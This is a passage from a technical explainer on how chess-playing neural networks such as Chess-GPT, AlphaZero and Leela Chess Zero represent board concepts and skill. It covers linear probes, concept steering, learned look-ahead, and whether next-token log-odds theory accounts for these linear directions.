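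As with blunders, the depth for the model's best alternative to the fork rose in the same positions, by 0.22 to 0.29 layers, even though that move became less likely. Growing confidence in the fork therefore doesn't fully explain the effect. The effect also doesn't depend simply on how far ahead a player has to look, since mates in one, two and three moves showed similar increases.

Litman's method could also test Chess-GPT's skill vector without relying on win rates. If the vector affects Chess-GPT the way the rating input affects Maia-3, steering towards strong play should make some later heads contribute more to particular moves, while adding a random vector of the same length should not.

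## Chess concepts in AlphaZero, which never saw text

Chess-GPT learned from games between people, so its directions for pieces and skill might depend on features specific to human play or written moves. AlphaZero can help test this because it learned only from games against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in its activations. Most earlier networks with human-understandable concepts had learned from human data, and some had human categories built into their outputs.

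### From a board to a move

AlphaZero's network receives a position as a stack of 8-by-8 grids called planes. Twelve planes show the pieces, one for each kind of piece on each side, and two more record repetitions. The network gets these 14 planes for the current position and for each of the seven before it. Seven more planes give the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters, for a total of 119 planes (14 × 8 + 7).

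When Black is to move, AlphaZero's input shows the board turned around, so the player to move always starts from the same side. This gives AlphaZero the distinction between "mine" and "yours" that Othello-GPT, and apparently Chess-GPT, had to learn.

The planes pass through 20 residual blocks, which correspond roughly to a transformer's layers. From the second block on, each block computes an update *g* from the previous activations *z*, adds it to them and replaces any negative results with zero:

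$$z^{l} = \max\left(0,\; z^{l-1} + g^{l}(z^{l-1})\right)$$

This running total resembles the residual stream of a transformer. It has 256 activations for each square, or 16,384 in total, compared with 512 for each character in Chess-GPT. Each block computes its update with two convolutions, which combine each square only with its immediate neighbours. Information about a bishop on a1 therefore needs several blocks to reach h8, whereas attention in a transformer can draw on any earlier character in a single layer.

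After the last block, the network splits into a value head and a policy head. The value head outputs the expected result of the game as a number between −1 and 1. The policy head outputs a probability for each move. It computes 73 scores for each starting square: 56 for moves in a straight line (eight directions and up to seven squares), eight for knight moves and nine for promotions to a piece other than a queen. A softmax turns the 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 scores into probabilities.

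During play, AlphaZero combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. Leela Chess Zero follows the same design. Sandmann and colleagues explain that its search visits a move more often if the policy head gives the move a high probability or if it leads to positions that the value head rates highly.

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations of this kind for each move of its training games. The policy head then learned to predict the search's results by minimising

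$$L = -\sum_m \pi_m \ln p_m$$

where π is the share of visits that move *m* received and *p* is the network's probability for it. If 80% of the visits went to e4 and 20% to d4, the loss is lowest when the network gives these moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Chess-GPT minimises the same quantity over characters, with all of the target's weight on the character that came next in a human game. AlphaZero's value head learned from the results of the self-play games. The training run that McGrath and colleagues studied lasted a million steps, with 4,096 positions in each.

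### Which concepts allow a fair comparison

Testing whether AlphaZero represents the piece on each square would be trivial, because its input already contains the answer. A fair comparison with language models has to use derived concepts, such as whether the opponent is threatening mate, which a network must compute even when it is given the board.

Chess-GPT's skill probe has no counterpart in McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero. Estimating the players' strength would do little to improve AlphaZero's predictions, because the same network plays both sides in self-play and the training buffer holds only the latest million positions. The policy target also comes from a search of the position, which doesn't depend on anyone's rating.

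The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine. This function scores features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote the other 116 concepts themselves, including many yes-or-no facts, such as whether a player has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, or whether the opponent could give mate immediately if the player passed.

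For a concept with numerical values *c*, the probe minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (w\cdot z_n + b - c_n)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_i |w_i| + |b|\right)$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second penalises large weights, so a weight stays at zero unless using it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The resulting probe is sparse, meaning it uses only a small fraction of the 16,384 activations. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues passed the weighted sum through the logistic function, which converts it into a number between 0 and 1.

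They trained most probes on 100,000 positions from human games in the ChessBase archive and tested them on another 30,000. Because the test positions were fixed, they could compare AlphaZero at different stages of training, between which its own games would have differed greatly. But the results describe how the network represents positions that people reach, which may not be typical of its own play.

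The measure of accuracy for numerical concepts is the coefficient of determination, *r*²:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here *ĉ* is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the average value of the concept. Suppose the concept's values in three positions are −2, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2. Always predicting the average would give 8, so *r*² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, the measure is accuracy rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

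McGrath and colleagues used two controls. They trained the same kind of probe on the input planes, to measure how well a sparse weighted sum of the raw input could predict a concept. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that a probe could not fit arbitrary labels. They had no separate random-weights control, but they probed the network throughout training. The earliest versions serve much the same purpose because their weights were still close to random.

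### When and where concepts become readable

Early in training, the probes barely predict Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of a position. Their accuracy begins to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps on, *r*² is above 0.75 after 10 network blocks, so the probes' typical error is at most half the standard deviation of the scores.

Many other concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. At first, it gave the four standard replies to 1.e4 (c5, c6, e5 and e6) a combined probability of 20%, the same as if it chose evenly among all 20 legal replies. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, their share grew to 80%. A second training run produced very similar probe results.

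Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He found that AlphaZero handled material crudely at 16,000 training steps and well at 32,000, and that later versions evaluated king safety better. McGrath and colleagues found the same order when they predicted the value head's output from Stockfish's evaluation terms. Material mattered from about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000.

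The probe for mate threats becomes more accurate throughout the network. Recognising such a threat requires working out what the opponent could do next, so McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead without AlphaZero's search. Probes become able to detect checks and possible queen captures over the first few blocks. This is expected, because the network is convolutional and can detect an attack from a distance only after information has crossed the squares in between.

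Probes read three of Stockfish's terms (threats, material and imbalance) most easily in early blocks of the trained network and much less easily in later ones. The network may compute with these terms and then discard them, or it may store them in a non-linear form. The board in Chess-GPT is also easiest to read before the last layer.

Stockfish's material term depends partly on where the pieces stand. McGrath and colleagues also probed a plain count, in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A sparse probe can predict either player's total from the raw input, probably because both totals fall as the game goes on, so a few inputs give a good estimate. The probe can't predict the difference between the totals from the input, but it can from the trained network, and it does better in deeper blocks.

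Chess-GPT's skill probe might itself add up separate pieces of evidence, but a sparse probe is much less able to do this. The sparse probe's success suggests that AlphaZero's network has already combined the two players' pieces into a compact measure of who is ahead.

The probes did poorly on some concepts, many of which concern pawns. For example, they could not accurately read how many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. For a few concepts, the probes' scores stayed near zero in every block. McGrath and colleagues suggest this may be because a sparse probe can use only a few activations, and there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece.

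In 12 of the test positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off, it rated White too highly. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, as often happens halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search continues until the exchange is over, but AlphaZero's network has to take them into account, which explains these errors. An *r*² below 1 can therefore reflect a real difference between AlphaZero's evaluation and Stockfish's, as well as information the probe failed to recover.

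*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) found similar probe results in AlphaZero-style networks for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. It also used behavioural tests to link the concepts to how the networks played.

### What the probes could miss

A sparse probe can underestimate what a network represents. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks a queen under attack by activating a unit on the queen's square. A probe would need a weight for each of the 64 squares to detect every case, but the sparsity penalty might leave weights only on the squares where queens are most often attacked. The probe would then miss attacks on queens elsewhere.

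A sparse probe, like any other, may also detect something that is only correlated with the concept, and testing on new positions doesn't rule this out if the correlation holds there too. Stockfish's terms are also hard to interpret because they combine facts about the position with its designers' judgement of how much each fact matters. A low score for "threats" could mean that the network doesn't compute threats or that it weights them differently than Stockfish does.

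McGrath and colleagues did not edit AlphaZero's activations to test whether its moves would change. They point out that it is hard to change one chess concept without changing others. If a queen is pinned to its king, for instance, moving it out of reach of capture would put the king in check. Editing the activations directly would avoid constructing such a position, but it could put the network in a state unlike any it reached during training.

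### Concept vectors and four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, changed AlphaZero's activations. They first found, for each concept, a sparse vector *v* whose dot product with the activations, *v* · *z*, is higher for positions that have the concept than for positions that lack it. At the end of the residual blocks, this ordering held in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces and in 76% for Stockfish's concepts. It also held in 92% of cases for the themes of the Strategic Test Suite, a set of chess puzzles with 100 positions for each theme.

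To amplify a concept, they replaced the activations *z* with

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

where α controls the mixture and β the size of the added vector. AlphaZero's policy head then chose more of the correct moves in puzzles on the matching theme. The gain was largest for the vectors that had done best at separating new positions.

The best value of β overall was only 0.01. If α is 0.5, for example, the formula halves the original activations and adds a vector just 0.5% as long as they were. Some of the effect could therefore come from shrinking the activations, and the experiment had no random vector for comparison. But shrinkage alone cannot easily explain why the better vectors helped more, because the formula shrinks the activations equally for every vector.

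Schut and colleagues also looked for concepts that people might not know. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a vector that consistently scored positions in the chosen line higher than those in the rejected lines, or lower if the plan was meant to avoid something.

Two filters removed most of the candidate concept vectors. The first tested whether a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples and then choose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only vectors that could be built more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

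Four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik and Hou Yifan, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each attempted 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then attempted the same number of new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
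| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

These percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The improvement is suggestive, but the puzzles before and after were different and may not have been equally hard. No comparison group practised on unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may simply have become better at guessing what AlphaZero would play.

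Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for linear vectors that represent concepts, and found some that affect the network's moves and perhaps some that people can learn from. Because they searched only for linear vectors, the study does not establish that AlphaZero stores all its concepts linearly.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The mate-threat probe suggests that AlphaZero's network looks one move ahead, and experiments on Leela provide more direct evidence of this kind of computation. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), studied a version of Leela that is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters. It receives the board, has a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, and learned from the search results of an earlier Leela model.

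Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each has a best line of at least three moves, starting with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board, and measured how far the log-odds of the correct first move fell. At layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying those for the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

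One attention head carries information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Setting the single attention weight for this connection to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the destination of the third move. If *h* is a square's vector of activations and *t* is the destination of the first move, the probe gives each square *y* the score

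$$s_y = h_y^\top M h_t$$

and predicts the square with the highest score. The matrix *M* contains the learned weights. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. Its score multiplies activations from two squares, so the result does not show that a weighted sum could read the future move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could still read the seventh move, but only weakly, and the effects varied greatly with the type of position. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares used by one line often made the network switch to the other.

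The network can find a winning move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on puzzles where a middle layer has the winning move but the final output does not, and the look-ahead worked much as before. When they ran the search that would produce the training target for these positions, it gave the winning move 93.1% of the visits on average, so the network's final output did not match what it was trained to predict.

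Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the computations of a newer Leela network into sparse features. In one position they describe, White can give mate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, and the network gives this move a probability of 28.75%. One feature marks the squares that an opposing rook defends. When they copied its activation onto h7, as if a rook were defending the pawn, the probability fell to 9.32%.

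This intervention is similar to Chess-GPT's board edits, but it changes a derived fact without moving any pieces. It is a single example, but Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind the network's top two moves in many positions. On average, only about 7% of the features that mattered most for either move mattered for both, so the network seems to evaluate the two moves largely separately.

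### How the two models compare

| | Chess-GPT | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 16 million human games | Games against itself |
| Input | Characters of PGN, without a board | The current board, seven earlier ones, castling rights and move counters |
| Training target | The next character | The search's visits to each move, and the result of the game |
| Output | A softmax over 32 characters | A softmax over 4,672 moves, and an expected result |
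| Architecture | Transformer with 8 or 16 layers | Convolutional network with 20 residual blocks |
| Probe | Linear, using all 512 activations | Sparse linear or logistic, using few of 16,384 activations |
| Concepts read | The piece on each square, and the players' skill | Stockfish's terms and other facts derived from the board |
| Controls | Networks with random weights | Raw input, random targets and early stages of training |
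| Causal evidence | Board edits change which moves the model plays, and skill vectors change its win rate | Amplifying concept vectors changes its moves in puzzles |

AlphaZero shows that a network does not need human games or written moves to represent chess concepts in a form that can be read out with a weighted sum. Litman similarly calls AlphaZero an ideal independent test because it never trained on human data. People still chose the concepts and supplied the test positions, but neither affected how the network learned.

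Comparing the two models cannot show whether the softmax causes the linear structure, because both have one and both learn by matching its probabilities to a target. Both also add an update to their activations at each layer. The models differ in many other ways, so it is hard to explain why one represents a particular concept more clearly. For example, a probe might detect a threat more accurately in AlphaZero because AlphaZero receives the board as input, trains on search results or has a larger network.

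Stockfish's total score is also a poor example of information that a network never outputs, because AlphaZero's value head outputs a closely related evaluation. Mate threats are a better example because neither the policy head nor the value head outputs whether one exists, even though a threat affects both the best move and the expected result.

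## Whether next-token log-odds can explain these directions

Chess-GPT and AlphaZero differ in their inputs, training games and architecture, but both end in a softmax, where the log-odds of two outputs are a weighted sum of the activations just before it. Perhaps learning the right log-odds makes a network represent concepts as directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) develops this explanation mathematically. It argues that linear structure comes from learning how likely each output is in each context, and does not depend on a particular architecture. Both chess networks learn such probabilities.

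### King and queen

Jiang and colleagues treat text as generated from a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a word refers to royalty or to a woman. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The open concepts then take random values, with probabilities that depend on the settled ones, and the completed list determines the next word, here "king" or "queen". The network scores word *y* after context *x* as *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*), where *f*(*x*) is the final activation vector and *g*(*y*) is the word's vector of unembedding weights. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

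Suppose men outnumber women three to two whenever the context leaves gender open. A network that has learned this makes "king" 1.5 times as likely as "queen" and "man" 1.5 times as likely as "woman". For every such context,

$$(g_{\text{king}} - g_{\text{queen}})\cdot f(x) = \ln 1.5 = (g_{\text{man}} - g_{\text{woman}})\cdot f(x)$$

The two differences therefore have the same projection onto every *f*(*x*), so "king" minus "queen" can differ from "man" minus "woman" only in directions perpendicular to all these activation vectors. Such directions don't affect the probabilities in these contexts. Jiang and colleagues prove that the differences are parallel for any concept whose log-odds are the same for every pair of words and in every context that leaves the concept open.

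This condition holds if the concepts are independent, but real text often violates it. If most nurses in the training text are women, the odds after "The nurse is a" differ from those after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", and the proof fails. Jiang and colleagues call the condition stringent, so they add a second result about gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error.

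The second result concerns contexts that settle the concept. After "The king's daughter will one day be a", the probability of "king" should be zero. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps increasing the difference between the two scores. Suppose *f*(*x*) is (1, 1) in contexts that settle on "male" and (−1, 1) in those that settle on "female", and let "king" minus "queen" be (*a*, *b*). The odds of the wrong word in the two kinds of context add up to

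$$L = e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-(a-b)}$$

Gradient descent lowers this sum by increasing *a* without limit and shrinking *b* towards zero. With small steps from (0.5, 1), which is 63 degrees away from (1, 0), *b* falls to about 0.013 by the time *a* reaches 5. The final direction of "man" minus "woman" is the same from any starting point because it depends only on the two activation vectors.

Jiang and colleagues prove this for fixed activations. They also prove that if the activations train too, from suitable starting values, the difference between "male" and "female" activations aligns with the unembedding differences. Explaining probes requires this second result, because probes read activations, not unembedding weights. The proofs cover a simplified part of next-token prediction, in which the network learns about a single concept.

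Simulations suggest that the result holds more widely. Jiang and colleagues generated data from three to seven concepts with random dependencies and trained a model to predict the data. The differences for each concept were nearly parallel, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, a language model trained on ordinary text, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was closer in direction to the unembedding differences for related word pairs than to those for unrelated pairs. These similarities were lower than in the simulations.

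### What the next character reveals

The proofs assume that the next token determines the value of every concept. "King" does this, since it is both royal and male. In a chess game, an N after "12." shows that White has a knight and is about to move it, but not whether there is a pawn on a2, and it is hardly any evidence of whether White is rated 1500 or 2100.

The assumption also limits how many concepts there can be. With *m* yes-or-no concepts there are 2<sup>*m*</sup> combinations, and each needs its own token. Chess-GPT's 32 characters are enough for five concepts, and the 72 tokens of Davis and colleagues' UCI model are enough for six. But representing which squares are empty already takes 64 concepts, one for each square.

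No two characters differ only in whether a pawn stands on a2, so the theorem has no pair of unembedding vectors to apply to. Jiang and colleagues say they made the assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that it may fail in real language models. Their simulations still produced linear structure when they left out some combinations of concepts, but each remaining combination had its own token.

The next character sometimes depends on where a pawn stands. Suppose the text ends in "12.a", so White is moving the a-pawn, and captures are impossible. With no pieces in the way, a pawn on a2 can go to a3 or a4, while a pawn on a3 can only go to a4. The log-odds of "3" against "4" are a weighted sum of the final activations and have to differ between the two boards, so this pair of characters is a chess equivalent of "king" and "queen".

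One character earlier, at the period, the next character can only be one of the eight column letters, the five piece letters or the O of castling. An a-pawn move begins with "a" whether the pawn is on a2 or a3, so predicting which of these 14 characters comes next does not necessarily require telling the two boards apart. Yet researchers usually apply chess probes at the period, and the probes identify the contents of a2 and a3 there almost without error.

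### The last layer and the middle layers

In Jiang and colleagues' formula, the unembedding acts directly on *f*(*x*), so *f*(*x*) must be the vector after the last layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this proof and similar ones apply only to that vector, so researchers who cite them for claims about earlier layers go beyond what they prove.

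Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. In the studies that Lee and colleagues review, probing and steering for sentiment and political outlook worked best in the middle of the network. For a group of six traits that includes truthfulness and sycophancy, layer 15 of 28 worked best. The non-linear representations in their review most often came from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem. Chess-GPT's board is also easiest to read before the last layer, at layer 6 in the 8-layer model and layer 12 in the 16-layer model.

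The residual stream offers a possible way to extend the explanation to the middle layers. If a researcher adds a vector *v* at layer 5 and the later layers do not respond to it, *v* reaches the unembedding intact. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, it then changes the log-odds of N against B by

$$(u_N - u_B)\cdot v$$

which is the same change as if the researcher had added *v* at layer 8. If the direction for a pawn affected the output mainly by this route, editing it at layer 8 would work about as well as editing it at layer 5.

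Karvonen's single-layer edits contradict this, because they worked well at layer 5 but had almost no effect at layer 8. The comparison is inexact, because each layer has its own probe vectors and Karvonen does not report the scale used at each layer.

### Counting dimensions

None of these papers reports how many dimensions of the final vector affect the next token, but an upper limit is easy to calculate. Chess-GPT computes 32 scores from 512 activations. Adding the same number to all 32 scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter, and 31 differences determine all the others. Each difference is a projection of the vector onto one direction. After the final normalisation rescales the vector, the prediction therefore depends on at most 31 of its 512 dimensions, and at least 481 have no effect on the next character.

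Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 736 possible facts of the form "there is a black knight on c6", not counting pawns on the first and last rows, where they cannot stand. A 31-dimensional space would have to represent about 24 of these facts per dimension. Even the 64 facts about which squares are empty could not each have an independent direction in that space.

A board might still fit in 31 dimensions, because overlapping directions can be readable. Chess-GPT's middle layers have only 512 dimensions for the 736 facts, yet the probes get 99.6% of squares right. But 31 dimensions would require far more overlap than 512.

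The UCI model has 72 tokens, so its predictions depend on at most 71 of 768 dimensions. This is enough to represent one fact about each square. In UCI notation, a move begins with its starting square. When the model is choosing that square, the score for e2 should be high if the player to move has a movable piece there, and low otherwise. Log-odds can therefore explain a direction for "I have a movable piece on e2" in the last layer. They don't explain the directions for the type of piece or for the opponent's pieces.

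Balogh and Jelasity's models use almost the same vocabulary, with 71 tokens. In their model trained on 16 million human games, a linear probe on the last layer read 97.0% of squares correctly. They also trained a copy of the model both to predict the next token and to make the board readable by such a probe. The probe's accuracy rose to 100.0% after rounding. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was 2.158 with or without the added board goal.

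The last layer can therefore represent the board more clearly without any improvement in next-token prediction. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a linear representation and using it. The extra accuracy here seems to come from a representation that the network forms but doesn't use, and the dimensions that the output ignores would leave plenty of room for it.

Balogh and Jelasity trained other models to give equal probability to every legal token instead of predicting the move a player chose. The correct log-odds then depend only on which moves are legal. If next-token log-odds produced the board directions, this training should arguably have made the board easier to read. The board became harder to read for five of the six training sets, by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, and 0.3 points easier for the sixth. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the moves that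 players choose also depend on the whole board.

The changes to the vector that would most improve the board reading are nearly perpendicular to those that would most improve next-token prediction. Balogh and Jelasity conclude from this that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the vector. The angle alone is poor evidence for that because, as Lee and colleagues warn, even random concept vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. For the model trained on human games, the average cosine similarity was 0.034, and a typical pair of random vectors in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.036, positive or negative.

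A better test would measure how much of a probe direction's squared length lies in the 31 dimensions that affect Chess-GPT's output. A random direction would have 31/512, or about 6%, of its squared length there on average. If log-odds explain the board directions, the share for those directions should be far higher in the last layer. Karvonen's models and code are public, so the test would not require training a new chess model.

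### Pieces that the next move can name

The board affects Chess-GPT's output, even though no single character reveals it. A pawn on a2 makes some moves legal and blocks others, and may stay there for another 30 moves. A transformer uses its earlier activations when it predicts later characters, so recording the pawn's position long before the pawn moves can improve those predictions. One might therefore apply Jiang and colleagues' argument to the rest of the game instead of the next character, since a long continuation reveals much more of the board.

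The proof does not carry over to continuations. Let *A* and *B* be two ways for the game to continue, with characters *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, … and *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>, …. Their log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \sum_t \left[\ln p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}) - \ln p(b_t \mid x, b_{<t})\right]$$

where *a*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for the characters of *A* before *a*<sub>*t*</sub>. For the first character, both probabilities come from the same activation vector, so the sums in the softmax denominators cancel and leave a difference of two scores. Once the continuations diverge, the probabilities come from different vectors and the denominators no longer cancel. The total is therefore not, in general, a weighted sum of the current activations.

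The pawn's effect on later moves can explain why the network would represent the pawn, but not why it would do so along a direction, because the later layers are non-linear and could use the information in other forms.

If the directions came only from the log-odds of the next move, the pieces of the player to move should be much easier to read than the opponent's. This is because the piece that moves next always belongs to that player, and PGN doesn't name a captured piece. Karvonen's F1 scores, averaged over the six kinds of piece, are 0.997 for the player's own pieces and 0.990 for the opponent's in the 16-layer model, and 0.993 and 0.983 in the 8-layer model. On untrained networks, the averages are between 0.57 and 0.59.

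In the larger model, training therefore closes 99% of the gap between an untrained network's score and a perfect score for the player's own pieces, and 98% for the opponent's. In the smaller model, it closes 98% and 96%. The difference between the player's and the opponent's pieces is in the expected direction, but it is far too small to be explained only by which pieces the next move can name.

Pawns fit this explanation no better. A pawn move starts with the letter of the pawn's column, whereas a knight move starts with N wherever the knight stands, so the next character reveals more about where a pawn is. If the explanation were right, the player's own pawns should have the clearest directions. They rank second among the player's six kinds of piece in the 8-layer model but last in the 16-layer model, where they also score lower than the opponent's pawns.

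Even the small advantage for the player's own pieces may have another cause. The opponent has always just moved, so the latest change to the board usually involves one of the opponent's pieces, and the model has had less text in which to represent that change. Comparing only pieces that have stayed still for several moves would remove this difference. Researchers could also compare the player's own pieces that can move with those that cannot, such as a rook on a1 blocked by a pawn and a knight. If the log-odds of the next move matter, the movable pieces should be easier to read.

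In Othello, every move goes to an empty square, so the next token is never a square that already holds a disc. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe still identified the owner of nearly every disc.

### Skill

The next character doesn't reveal the players' strength either, so Jiang and colleagues' theorem does not strictly apply to skill. But skill affects the probabilities of many moves at once.

Suppose the player's weakness *s*, which is 0 for a strong player and 1 for a weak one, changes the log-odds of characters *i* and *j* by the same amount in every position:

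$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = b_{ij} + s\,(a_i - a_j)$$

Here *b* depends on the position and *a* is a fixed number for each character. If *a* is 0.5 higher for Q than for N, the odds of a queen move against a knight move are 1.65 times as high for a weak player in every position. A network can produce this pattern by adding *sv* to the final vector, where *v* satisfies *u*<sub>*i*</sub> · *v* = *a*<sub>*i*</sub> for every character. Skill would then need only one direction, which fits easily into 31 dimensions.

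The effect of skill usually depends on the position. A queen move may be a blunder in one position and the only good move in another, but a fixed vector at the last layer raises the score of the token Q by the same amount in both. To make blunders more likely, the network has to combine its estimate of skill with the board before the last layer. Log-odds can therefore explain a direction for general habits, such as moving the queen too often, but not one for the ability to choose the right move in a particular position.

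The skill probe is most accurate at the last layer, where Jiang and colleagues' proof applies, so in this respect the log-odds explanation fits skill better than it fits the board. However, some of that accuracy may come from the predicted move. The steering results are harder to interpret because, to make the model play better, Karvonen added the skill vector at each of the last four or five layers, so several layers could still combine it with the board.

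Researchers could add the skill vector only after the last layer. If that improved play as much as adding it earlier, skill would act mainly through fixed changes to the log-odds. If it had little effect, most of the improvement would depend on interactions with the position. Researchers could also measure how much of the skill direction lies in the 31 dimensions that affect the output. If log-odds explain the skill direction, that share should be well above the 6% expected by chance, even if the share for the board directions is not.

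### AlphaZero's policy head

Jiang and colleagues cite the work on AlphaZero as an example of linear structure outside language and expect their ideas to extend to other domains. But the log-odds of AlphaZero's moves are not a weighted sum of the activations that McGrath and colleagues probed, which all come from the 20 residual blocks.

The policy head comes after these blocks. As McGrath and colleagues describe, it applies two 1×1 convolutions, which combine the activations on each square separately. The first replaces negative results with zero, and the second produces the move scores. Schut and colleagues count the two convolutions as layers separate from the blocks.

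Suppose one unit in the policy head computes max(0, *z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>) from two activations in the last block, and the score of a move rises with the result. Raising *z*<sub>1</sub> from 1 to 2 leaves the result at 0 if *z*<sub>2</sub> is 3, but raises it from 1 to 2 if *z*<sub>2</sub> is 0, so no fixed weight on *z*<sub>1</sub> describes both cases. The log-odds are linear only in the activations between the two convolutions, which McGrath and colleagues did not probe.

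One non-linear step is a fairly small obstacle, because the log-odds remain linear as long as the same units stay above zero. The softmax could therefore still encourage directions in the last block, but it is much less likely to explain directions in earlier blocks. For many concepts, the probes' accuracy stops rising at around block 10, and the activations there pass through ten more non-linear blocks.

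Capacity is less of a problem in AlphaZero than in Chess-GPT. AlphaZero scores 4,672 moves, which gives up to 4,671 independent differences between scores, while McGrath and colleagues probed for 209 concepts. But the chosen move does not reveal every concept. A rook move, for example, gives little indication of whether the player has both bishops. Even if each move stood for a different combination of concepts, 4,672 moves could distinguish at most 12 independent yes-or-no concepts.

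The log-odds explanation fits Stockfish's terms for threats, material and imbalance worst. If log-odds in the softmax produced the directions for these terms, probes should predict the terms best near the policy head, but they predict them best in early blocks. McGrath and colleagues infer that these terms probably do not feed directly into the choice of move or the expected result.

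## Explanations that do not need the concept to be an output

Jiang and colleagues' proof covers concepts that the next token determines, but no single character in the record of a chess game determines the board or the players' strength. Two other explanations don't require the next token to determine the concept. One starts from the hidden causes of the text, and the other from how each layer of a network takes in information. A sceptic could also argue that the linear structure comes more from the probes and their labels than from the network.

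### Hidden causes of the text

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, treat concepts as hidden variables that shape both the text so far and the next token. A single token may be only weak evidence about a concept. If *x* is the text so far, *y* the next token and *c* one combination of values for all the concepts, their model is

$$p(x,y)=\sum_c p(c)\,p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)$$

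Given *c*, the earlier text doesn't help predict the next token. In chess, *c* must therefore include the board as well as the players' strength, because the board determines which moves are legal.

Liu and colleagues derive one equation from the log-odds of each token against a reference token, then solve the equations for the network's final vector. If the network has learned the correct next-token probabilities, that vector is

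$$f(x)=A\,\big[\ln p(c_i\mid x)\big]_i+b-r(x)$$

The square brackets hold a list with one log-probability for each combination of concept values. *A* and *b* are fixed, and *r*(*x*) is a remainder. The result depends on four conditions:

- The differences between the tokens' unembedding vectors span the whole activation space. With *d* activations, this takes at least *d* + 1 tokens.
- The text and the next token together almost settle the concepts, so the likeliest combination has probability 1 − ε, with ε close to zero.
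- Someone who saw only one token would believe nearly the same about the concepts whichever token it was. The difference has to shrink faster than 1/|ln ε|.
- In any given text, replacing one next token with another hardly changes the log-probability of any combination.

The condition on unembedding vectors is enough for the formula itself. The other three are there to make the remainder vanish.

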